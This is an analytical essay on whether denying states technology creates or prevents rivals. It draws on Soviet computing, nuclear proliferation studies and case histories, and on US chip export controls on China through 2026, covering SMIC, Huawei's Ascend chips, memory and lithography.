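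There is a lot of evidence that the Soviet economic system held back computing, at least in civilian industry. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and they risked missing them if installing new technology interrupted production. Goodman describes how the military, the KGB and the Communist Party could insist on good service for their computers, while ordinary users could only complain in the newspapers.

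Goodman also argues that Soviet leaders apparently hoped computers would make central planning work better and so spare them more fundamental reforms. But the planning system itself was making computers difficult to produce and use.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* likewise concludes that the Soviet economy did more harm than CoCom, because the country obtained much of the technology it wanted but struggled to absorb and spread it. The article says Chinese firms are much better at absorbing foreign technology. But it also cites the economist Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology and thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. He could be right even if central planning did most of the damage to civilian computing.

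Japanese firms also copied IBM's designs, and Goodman calls them the most successful at it, so copying does not inevitably leave a country behind. But Japan belonged to CoCom and could buy American technology, and its firms competed for customers. Because Japan differed from the Soviet Union in both its economy and its access to technology, its success cannot show which mattered more.

East Germany had a planned economy and faced the same embargo, yet it made better computers than the Soviet Union. Its ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system and was somewhat faster than the IBM model it most resembled. This suggests that good engineering could overcome some of the problems of central planning. However, the CIA thought East German engineers had also benefited from access to technology in West Germany. If so, they succeeded partly because the embargo was less effective against them.

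The Soviet Union gives little support to the argument that denying a country technology creates a strong rival. Its computer factories had almost the whole home market to themselves, and the state paid their fixed costs, so the entry condition was easy to meet. But that condition explains only why a producer starts, not whether its products will be good. The French cotton spinners protected by Napoleon's blockade still had to compete with one another, whereas a Soviet factory could meet its plan with computers that hardly worked.

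The Soviet case is equally poor evidence that denial prevents such rivals from emerging. With free access to Western computers, the Soviet Union would still have had quotas, poor service and a shortage of good programmers, and it might have bought IBM machines instead of learning to make its own. The controls probably slowed Soviet computing somewhat, but nobody has shown that the country would have built a competitive industry without them.

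## How often have denied states succeeded, once the failures are counted?

France, India and the Soviet Union are famous cases partly because they succeeded. Measuring how often denied states succeed requires counting the failures too. Nuclear weapons are the best technology to study, because researchers have spent decades looking for every government that tried to build them, including those that gave up.

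### Counting the attempts

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. (The figure for launches is sixteen in another published summary of the paper.)

The success rate depends on how a list separates exploring nuclear weapons from trying to build them. Two of the main lists use rules from the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. Under these rules, a state explores nuclear weapons if it seriously considers building them but takes no major steps. It pursues them once it takes an important step, such as a decision by cabinet-level officials or developing equipment that has no other use. Jo and Gartzke, who compiled a rival list, count a programme from the year the country's highest decision-maker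 authorised it.

Even researchers who start from the same rules disagree about the failures. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans 2012) lists 17 states that pursued the bomb, ten of which succeeded. Hymans left out Argentina because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He added Syria and Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered a project in 1974 that failed.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses a later version of Way's list, which includes Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as failures but leaves out Yugoslavia. It counts only the 17 programmes since 1954, of which seven succeeded. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already succeeded by then, so the full list has ten successes in twenty attempts.

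The United States should come out of all these counts, because it was first and nobody had the technology to refuse it.

| Who is counted, leaving out the United States | States | Acquired weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that at least explored (Bleek) | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| States that launched a programme (Bleek) | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| States that pursued the bomb (Hymans) | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| States that pursued the bomb (Miller's list, plus the Soviet Union and Britain) | 19 | 9 | 47% |

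About half of the states that seriously tried have therefore succeeded. Almost all of them were refused help by someone, but many got it from another government or a smuggler. The table shows how states did when denial was incomplete, and fewer would probably have succeeded if nobody had helped them.

### The slowdown after 1970

Hymans noticed that nuclear weapons projects have become slower and less successful, even though the science is now decades old. All seven projects on his list that began before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten that began later did. He measures a project's length from the decision to build a bomb until the first successful test, or until the state had usable weapons if it did not test.

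| Project began | Succeeded (years taken) | Did not succeed (years until abandoned) |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–1964 | United States (3), Soviet Union (4), Britain (6), France (6), China (9), India (10), Israel (15) | None |
| 1970–2001 | South Africa (5), Pakistan (18), North Korea (29) | Syria (6), South Korea (8), Iraq (9), Brazil (12), Yugoslavia (13), Libya (33); Iran unresolved after 26 |

He reports that the average successful project took about seven years before 1970 and about 17 years afterwards, though his figures average 7.6 and 17.3 years. The later average comes from only three countries, and one of them, South Africa, finished faster than every earlier state except the United States and the Soviet Union.

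Some of the dates are also disputed. Hymans dates Israel's success to about 1973, but many historians think it had built its first crude weapons by the June 1967 war. Using that date would lower the early average to 6.7 years. He dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he judges that its 2006 test failed. Counting the 2006 test as a success would lower the later average to 16.3 years, so the slowdown would remain.

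The perfect record before 1970 is less certain, because Australia, Egypt and Taiwan all began working towards a bomb in the 1950s or 1960s and later stopped. Adding them to Hymans's list would make the early record seven out of ten, and adding Argentina would make the later one three out of eleven. The success rate would still fall from 70 to 27 per cent between the two periods.

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans blames the decline mainly on bad management. In the early projects, including the Soviet one, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work. Many later projects belonged to governments in which one leader could overrule the experts and promote loyal people over competent ones. The unsuccessful states had higher average incomes per person when they started than the successful ones, so lack of money does not explain the failures. Iraq spent about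 a billion dollars and produced no highly enriched uranium.

Hymans doubts that international controls caused the slowdown, because inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. But some denials were already working in the 1970s. Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan tried to buy plants for enriching uranium or for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Miller notes that each time, the United States wholly or partly succeeded in stopping the sale or attaching stricter safeguards. Bad management and denial could both have contributed to the slowdown, and there are too few cases to separate their effects.

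### Did help or refusal produce more nuclear states?

Several statistical studies have tested whether help affects a state's chances of getting the bomb, and most find that states that received help did better than states that did not. If refusing a state made it more likely to succeed, the states that received help should have done worse.

Matthew Kroenig's 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb* examines the most dangerous kind of help, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. Miller describes this as the transfer of bomb designs, enrichment technology or reprocessing technology, which extracts plutonium. Kroenig followed countries year by year through the second half of the twentieth century and found that those that had received this help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

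The main weakness of this result is that recipients are not a random group. A government that tries to buy a plutonium plant often already wants a bomb, so it might have succeeded without the help. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has also argued that foreign assistance can hold a programme back. Iraq may be an example, since Hymans says its project depended on unreliable and exploitative suppliers.

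In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Gartzke and Kroenig report that Brown and Kaplow found something similar for technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

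Miller objects that agreements often led to very little. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller therefore counted reactors instead of agreements. In an average year between 1954 and 2000, 0.51 per cent of countries with a power reactor running or under construction started a weapons programme, compared with 0.20 per cent of other countries.

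That gap mostly disappeared once Miller took account of income and industry. Countries with reactors still had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but a difference that size could easily be chance. Countries with a basic industrial base had about seven times the odds of those without one. Reactors also made little difference to whether states that pursued the bomb acquired it. Since 1954, four of the nine that had a nuclear energy programme at the time succeeded, as did three of the eight that didn't.

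Miller thinks civilian reactors make a bomb easier to build but also make the attempt more likely to be caught and punished. Reactors attract inspectors and spies, and most run on imported fuel, which suppliers can cut off. In 2017, 31 countries operated power reactors, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type. Selling a country a reactor can therefore give the supplier more influence than refusing to, once the country relies on foreign fuel.

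Fuhrmann and Miller therefore disagree about whether civilian help spreads nuclear weapons. Neither found that withholding it does.

### The states that never started

A count of attempts leaves out states that denial deterred from trying. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American policy has worked best at deterring such states. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made sanctions against new nuclear programmes a credible threat. Miller tested the effect using statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

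He found that sanctions had not stopped programmes already under way, but that the threat of sanctions had deterred states from starting them. States that relied on the United States for trade and protection were the most likely to hold back. After the late 1970s, only isolated governments with little to lose pursued the bomb. Studying only the states that were sanctioned therefore makes sanctions look useless.

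This is another possible explanation for the slowdown that Hymans found. If well-connected, capable states stopped trying, the states still trying would be less competent on average, and the success rate would fall even if building a bomb became no harder.

Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can observe a programme that never began. A state that relies on the United States for protection has less need for its own bomb, so it might have held back even without the threat of sanctions. Gartzke and Kroenig cite research by Bleek and Lorber that found security guarantees reduced the incentive to build nuclear weapons. The deterrent effect attributed to the threat of sanctions could therefore come partly from the protection.

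Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, compared the policies governments use against nuclear programmes and found that some of the best-known coercive ones were the most likely to backfire. Offers of lasting cooperation were the most likely to work. This gives critics of denial some support, although coercion includes much more than refusing to sell technology.

### Could a modest state do it alone?

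*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the strongest case that denying nuclear technology no longer works. It focuses on the gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving more of the useful uranium-235 near the centre. Engineers connect many centrifuges in a chain to enrich the uranium a little more at each step.

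Kemp studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries, using declassified American and British studies as well. He concludes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. He attributes this to countries becoming better at engineering while the technology stood still. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". According to MIT News, he found that today's controls would not have stopped past programmes. A centrifuge plant is also easy to hide.

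Kemp's evidence concerns centrifuges, though, and a state needs more than centrifuges to make a weapon. It has to run thousands of them reliably for months, turn the enriched gas into metal and design a bomb that works. Hymans stresses that organising the people who do this is much harder than learning the science. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons, only Pakistan made its first ones with uranium from centrifuges, and it had stolen the centrifuge design. Kemp shows that export controls probably cannot keep a determined state from enriching uranium, but no state has yet built its first bomb using centrifuges it developed without help.

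### China after the Soviet advisers left

China's atomic bomb project began in 1955, with a great deal of Soviet help. Goswami's essay for the Takshashila Institution counts 156 major Soviet industrial projects in China, which brought factories, blueprints and trained engineers. The Soviet Union also supplied equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In 1957 it promised China a sample bomb, but it refused to deliver one in 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960.

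China tested its first bomb, made with uranium from Lanzhou, on 16 October 1964, four years after the advisers left. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from political interference. The project finished three years ahead of schedule. That was fortunate for China, because Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and it disrupted the nuclear submarine project by sending scientists to work on farms.

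The denial did not start this programme, but China did finish it without its main supplier. Goswami goes further and argues that the American embargo of 1950 created the rival it was meant to contain, because it pushed China towards the Soviet Union. However, the two countries had signed an alliance in February 1950, months before the Korean War led to the embargo, though the embargo may have made China more dependent on Soviet help.

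### Pakistan and Libya bought from the same network

Pakistan decided in January 1972 to build a nuclear bomb, weeks after losing a war with India and more than two years before India's nuclear test led suppliers to tighten their controls. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* explains that Pakistan's enrichment programme relied partly on technology stolen from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. In 1975, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for one of Urenco's Dutch contractors, brought home centrifuge designs and the names of firms that made the parts.

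Many of those firms then sold to Pakistan, and China later gave it a bomb design. Hymans dates Pakistan's first usable weapons to about 1990, 18 years after the decision. Goswami calls the controls on enrichment after 1974 an "Iron Gate", a nearly impassable barrier, but Pakistan got through while they were in force. It did so mostly by taking and buying foreign technology, so it is a better example of leaky controls than of self-reliance.

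Khan later sold the technology abroad. Braun and Chyba describe how Pakistan, Libya, Iran, North Korea and others traded nuclear and missile technology through overlapping secret networks, which made the traditional suppliers' refusals much less effective. A state that had overcome denial was helping others do the same, as critics of denial would predict.

Libya shows how little a country may get from buying nuclear technology from smugglers. It had wanted a bomb since 1970, and by the early 2000s A. Q. Khan's network had sold it centrifuges, parts for thousands more and a bomb design. But Libya never assembled a working enrichment plant. It gave up the programme in late 2003, soon after Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying more centrifuge parts, and much of the equipment went to the United States.

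Pakistan and Libya had many of the same designs and some of the same suppliers. But Pakistan had many trained scientists and engineers who could work out why a machine failed and make a better one, while Libya had very few. Libya might have got further if it had not made a deal with the United States and Britain, but after 33 years it was still waiting for parts.

### Israel's fighter with an American engine

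France was Israel's main supplier of combat aircraft until June 1967, when de Gaulle stopped arms deliveries as war approached. France kept 50 Mirage fighters that Israel had ordered. Israel responded by building its own version of the Mirage, with help from drawings stolen by a Swiss engineer, Alfred Frauenknecht. It then developed a better aircraft, the Kfir, which entered service in 1975.

The embargo clearly prompted Israel to build the Kfir fighter, since Israel would otherwise have flown the Mirages it had ordered. But the Kfir, often cited as a success of self-reliance, used an American engine, the same type as in the Phantoms that the United States had begun delivering to Israel in 1969. Israel had become capable in fighter aircraft without having an independent industry, and in 1977 the United States used its control over the engine to block a sale of Kfirs to Ecuador.

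### China's space station and supercomputer

Arguments against denial often cite China's space station, Tiangong. In April 2011 the US Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate with China. China finished the station in 2022.

The American ban did not lead China to start building its space station, Tiangong. China had already approved a plan for human spaceflight in 1992, with a station as its third stage, and had approved the station itself in 2010. It launched a small test laboratory only five months after the ban. Russia had helped in the 1990s by selling China spacecraft technology and training two of its astronauts. However, earlier American reluctance to let China join the International Space Station may have made the government more determined to have its own. Tiangong is smaller than the Russian station Mir, which was complete by 1996.

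The second example is the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from selling chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest in the world. In June 2016 TaihuLight took first place using Chinese-designed processors. China appeared to have replaced Intel's chips in little more than a year.

But nobody could have designed that processor and built the machine so quickly. A Sunway supercomputer had already run on Chinese processors from the same family in 2011. TaihuLight also belonged to a different computing centre from the one that had wanted Intel's chips. It was less impressive on tasks that move a lot of data in and out of memory, and was slower than Tianhe-2 and an older Japanese machine in a 2016 test of this kind.

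The upgrade to Tianhe-2 is a better test of the refusal's effect. Its engineers replaced the Intel accelerators, which do most of the calculating, with Chinese ones. They finished at least two years late and kept Intel's main processors. The refusal gave them a reason to use the Chinese accelerator, but they had probably been working on it already, since they announced it within months of the refusal.

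### What the failures lacked

Eleven states appear as failures on Hymans's list, Miller's list or both, counting Iran, whose outcome Hymans left open. Nine states other than the United States succeeded, so the success rate is 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent. Denial has therefore not reliably produced or prevented nuclear states.

The unsuccessful states failed for different reasons. Libya had equipment but too few people who could use it. Yugoslavia's generals failed to deliver what Tito had ordered, according to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013) of Hymans's book. Iraq had money and scientists, but Saddam Hussein's government managed them badly, and the 1991 Gulf War ended the project. An Israeli air strike destroyed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, before it could produce any plutonium.

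A lack of ability is a weaker explanation for South Korea and Taiwan. Both were becoming major manufacturers of electronics, and some nuclear experts have thought that an industrial society like Taiwan could build a bomb within three years of deciding to. They stopped because the United States, which they needed for trade and defence, pressed them to. The same pressure would have much less effect on a country that didn't depend on the states applying it.

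## What has China's chip industry built since 2019?

The United States has been denying China advanced chips and chipmaking machines in stages since May 2019. China is better placed to overcome this than any country discussed so far. Its home market is far larger than France's or India's, its government pays much of the fixed cost, and it does not rely on the United States for its defence as South Korea and Taiwan did.

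By late 2026 Chinese firms were mass-producing their own AI chips, but in far smaller numbers than Nvidia sold. They made the chips largely on foreign machines, using a manufacturing process close to one that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduced in 2018.

### How factories make a chip, and where the chokepoints are

Engineers design a chip with software that comes mostly from a few firms, led by Cadence and Synopsys of the United States. A factory builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and another machine etches the pattern into the film. The factory repeats this dozens of times, cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies, and packages the ones that work. An AI chip usually also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory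 chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM.

Lithography is the step in chipmaking where China is most constrained. It has never received one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, because the Dutch government has not allowed the export. The older alternative is an immersion scanner, which shines longer-wavelength light through a film of water. It can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure, but the tightest lines on a "7 nm" chip are about 40 nanometres apart or less. (Names such as "7 nm" label a generation of chips and do not measure any part of them.) A factory can print these tighter lines by splitting the pattern over several exposures, but each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of misalignment, so more chips fail.

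### What Washington has controlled

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei goes on the Entity List | American firms need a licence to sell it parts or software |
| May and August 2020 | Foreign-made chip rule | Factories abroad that use American tools, including TSMC's, stop making Huawei's chips |
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for all of China | Nvidia can no longer sell China its best chips |
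| October 2023 | Tighter limits on both | Nvidia's modified chips for China are banned too |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more tools, with 140 new Entity List entries | China loses legal access to the best memory |
| 2025 | Reversals | Washington blocks Nvidia's H20 chip and readmits it, drops a worldwide licensing rule, and in December agrees to sell the stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | H200 licences case by case | Beijing blocks most of the imports |
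| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Data centres abroad need a licence to rent Chinese firms large amounts of computing power |

Several of these rules closed a gap in the previous one. The 2022 rule depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions that calculated just as quickly but exchanged data more slowly. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the Commerce Department replaced that test in 2023 with one based on computing power per unit of chip area.

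The US both loosened and tightened its export controls in 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May the Commerce Department dropped the worldwide rule and at the same time warned that using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American law. That month the department also cut off sales of chip-design software to China, then allowed them again in July.

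The H200 decision is the most useful of these for testing the objection to denial, because American officials had accepted part of that objection. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they seem to have concluded that selling China a chip one generation old would slow its push for independence, while withholding newer chips would protect the American lead. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of sale, including testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on Chinese sales at half of what American customers bought.

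China had largely declined to accept deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). By November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to cross the border. A few large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

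By then the Chinese government was protecting domestic chipmakers from competition with Nvidia, regardless of US export policy. Chinese chip firms could therefore decide whether to invest without having to guess how long an American ban would last.

The remote-access rule dealt with renting Nvidia's chips, the other way of getting them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" across linked data centres, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already renting out more than that must get a licence within 90 days to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The department also maintains that its 2023 rule already banned this renting, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)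 predicts will surprise many of the companies involved.

On 29 November, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten its chip controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times that cites Bloomberg.

### SMIC's factories

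Chinese companies often announce a product years before they can make it in quantity, so the table separates what they sell from what they are still testing or planning.

| Layer | In mass production | Sampled or on trial | Announced or planned | What is still foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor manufacturing | 7 nm-class chips | 5 nm-class pilot runs, reportedly | Several more advanced factories | Lithography machines and many other tools |
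| AI chips | Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950PR | – | Ascend 960DT, early 2027 | Design software, stockpiled TSMC dies |
| Memory | Ordinary and mobile memory | HBM3 | HBM3 in volume | Stockpiled HBM, some production tools |
| Tools | Etching, deposition and cleaning machines | Immersion scanner | EUV machine, 2028 or later | Most scanners, some optics and parts |

SMIC, a partly state-owned company based in Shanghai, is the only Chinese firm that mass-produces 7 nm-class processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. It had made a small 7 nm-class chip for bitcoin mining by 2021, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. TSMC had begun volume production at 7 nm in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind in making a complex chip. Like SMIC, TSMC had first used immersion scanners to make 7 nm chips, so SMIC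 knew the method would work.

SMIC's newer N+3 process made the Kirin 9030 processor for a Huawei phone released in late 2025. Some analysts describe N+3 as a 5 nm process. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown and places N+3 in the 7 nm class, with chips denser than SMIC's earlier ones but much less efficient than foreign rivals. In October 2020 Huawei launched phones with 5 nm processors that TSMC had made before the foreign-made chip rule cut off supply. The process used for Huawei's late-2025 phone was still less advanced than TSMC's 5 nm process.

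Nobody outside China has a reliable count of the advanced wafers its factories make. Morgan Stanley estimated about 8,000 a month in 2025 for processes of 12 nm and below, rising to 20,000 in 2027 and 50,000 in 2030, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*. Nikkei Asia's sources put the 7 nm and 5 nm capacity at 20,000 by early 2026, with plans for 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030, as relayed by MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026). This last figure is ten times Morgan Stanley's for 2030, but it is a plan, and meeting it would require many lithography machines that China cannot currently buy or make.

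SMIC's record sales are weak evidence about its production of AI chips. It shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million eight-inch wafers in the second quarter of 2026, so 8,000 twelve-inch wafers a month would be only about 2 per cent of its output. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that the surge in demand came mostly from power-management chips and other parts used around the main processors in data centres. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem for the processors themselves than chip design.

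The other problem is yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. *China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 Morgan Stanley report by Chan, Yu and colleagues, assumes a yield of 30 per cent for Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 25 per cent for the next chip from its rival Cambricon. The report's cost table adds an import charge to some Chinese-designed chips, apparently because a foreign factory makes them. It assumes yields of 55 to 80 per cent for those chips and 25 to 45 per cent for every chip without the charge. If the charge does mark foreign-made chips, the report assumes that more than half of the AI dies made in Chinese factories don't work.

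Low yields reduce the number of chips China gets more than they raise the cost of each one. A wafer holds 116 dies for the 950PR, of which about 35 would work. Each chip needs two working dies, so a wafer gives about 17 chips. The dies account for roughly $690 of each chip's total cost of about $3,200. Doubling the yield would therefore cut the cost of a chip by only about a tenth but double the number of chips from the same factory.

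### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei announced its first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, in October 2018, seven months before it went on the Entity List. TSMC made the chip, and after the 2020 rule Huawei redesigned it for SMIC but kept using TSMC's silicon. In 2024 investigators found that a newer Ascend chip contained a die TSMC had made for another Chinese company. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies through intermediaries. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips. Much of the apparently Chinese production in 2025 may therefore have come from Taiwan.

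In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that Huawei's 2026 target for its 950PR chip was 750,000 and that mass production began in April. That target is plausible on Morgan Stanley's assumptions. It would take about 43,000 wafers, a little under half of a year's output at 8,000 a month.

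Chan and colleagues compare the chips with Nvidia's H200. (They give the H200's peak speed as 1,979, which counts a mode that skips zeros and doubles the nominal figure. The table uses the ordinary speed.)

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 800 | 500 | about 990 |
| Modelled output running DeepSeek R1, tokens a second | 1,536 | 1,464 | 5,899 |
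| Price in China, yuan | 70,000 | 60,000 | 210,000 |

On these figures, the 950PR produces about a quarter as many tokens (the word fragments that a language model outputs) as the H200, at a little over a quarter of the price, so a buyer gets only about 13 per cent less output for each yuan spent on chips. This helps explain why Chinese companies are willing to use it to run finished models. But the results for Chinese chips are calculated from specifications, using a performance model tuned to match a result that Nvidia published for its own chip. Software problems could make the real gap larger.

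The H200 is also no longer Nvidia's best product. Chan and colleagues place Chinese chips roughly two generations behind American ones, and Nvidia claims its newer GB300 produces up to 50 times as many tokens as the H200 for the same power. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system. This works, but uses more electricity and more of the chips that SMIC struggles to make.

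At 8-bit precision, which is common for running models, a 950PR has about half the peak speed of an H200, so 750,000 of them would equal about 380,000 H200s. The H200s in Hong Kong that Beijing was keeping out therefore had more computing power than Huawei hoped to produce with its newest chip in a year.

Huawei has also announced chips that it does not yet sell. In September 2026 it said the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026, Global Times).

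### Memory

CXMT, China's main memory maker, mass-produces the ordinary memory used in computers and phones. Ma reports that in September 2026 it announced volume production on its fifth-generation process and two new chips for mobile devices, neither of which is HBM. According to press reports in late 2025, CXMT was sending samples of HBM3 to Huawei and aimed to mass-produce it in 2026. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022, so CXMT would be four years behind even if it met that target.

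Huawei has relied on stockpiled HBM in the meantime. Chinese firms bought a lot of it, mostly from Samsung, before the December 2024 export ban. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that they had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. It expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips.

For the 950PR, Huawei switched to memory that it describes as its own version of HBM, but that Chan and colleagues list as LPDDR5, the type used in phones. It moves about 1.6 trillion bytes a second, compared with 4.8 trillion on the H200. A chip running a language model has to read a large part of the model's stored numbers from memory for every token it produces, so slow memory leaves the chip idle much of the time. This is probably one reason the 950PR has half the H200's peak speed but only a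 quarter of its modelled output. The substitute lets Huawei keep producing chips when its stockpile of imported memory runs out, but it makes them slower.

### Chipmaking tools

Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching, deposition and cleaning. NAURA, AMEC and ACM Research sell machines for these steps in volume to Chinese factories. The Chinese government wants 70 per cent of silicon wafers to come from domestic suppliers in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese design software is further behind, and Chan and colleagues list Cambricon's reliance on Cadence and Synopsys as a risk to the company.

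Lithography is the weakest area. SMEE, the established Chinese maker, sells machines for much older generations of chip. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from a Shanghai start-up, Yuliangsheng. The scanner was designed for 28 nm chips, though a factory could use it for 7 nm with several exposures, and it reportedly resembled an ASML model from 2008. A scanner on trial may still need years of adjustment before it is reliable enough for mass production.

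In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The team had used parts from older ASML machines and had particular difficulty with the optics, which ASML buys from Zeiss. The government's target was to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team can move faster because it knows that the design works and can hire people who helped build it.

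SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on scanners that ASML sold to China before the Dutch government restricted their export in 2023 and 2024. These machines can run for decades, but they need spare parts and maintenance. Even Global Times, which has reason to stress Chinese progress, quoted the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang in November 2026 as saying that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

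### Where the 41 per cent comes from

Morgan Stanley's *China AI* (2026) puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 per cent in 2025 and forecasts 86 per cent by 2030. The 41 per cent figure is commonly misdated to 2026, in the claim that self-sufficiency rose from about 10 per cent in 2021.

The figure appears to be a share of spending. VnEconomy's account of an earlier report by the bank gives two sizes for the Chinese market in 2030, $51 billion and $67 billion, and a self-sufficiency rate of 76 per cent. Since 51 is 76 per cent of 67, the smaller number is almost certainly sales by Chinese chip companies and the larger one total spending on AI chips in China. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 31 per cent, close to the 33 per cent the bank reports.

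A rate defined this way counts a chip as Chinese if a Chinese company sells it. It would include chips from Iluvatar, a Shanghai designer that Chan and colleagues say still legally uses TSMC, and Ascend chips with TSMC dies and Samsung memory, so it does not show whether China has an independent industry.

The rate can also rise without any increase in Chinese output. Suppose Chinese firms sell $8 billion of chips and foreign firms sell $12 billion, for a rate of 40 per cent. If Washington or Beijing then blocks two-thirds of the imports, the rate rises to 67 per cent even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before. In 2021 Chinese firms could freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so some of the rise since then reflects the controls.

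The self-sufficiency rate can also fall while output rises. Morgan Stanley later raised its forecast for the 2030 market to $91 billion and lowered its forecast for the self-sufficiency rate to about 70 per cent, as 杨 reports in *大摩重磅报告：GPU与XPU，谁将胜出？*. That implies about $64 billion of Chinese sales, compared with $58 billion under the earlier forecast of 86 per cent.

Other measures give very different figures. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expected domestic chips to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end market in 2026. But in a June 2026 survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by Tom's Hardware, 60 Chinese technology executives said only 30 per cent of their AI chip budgets went to local products, though they planned to raise this to 46 per cent within a year. Domestic chips are gaining market share, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and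 Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate. These percentages don't measure how much computing power China produces.

### What would China have built without the controls?

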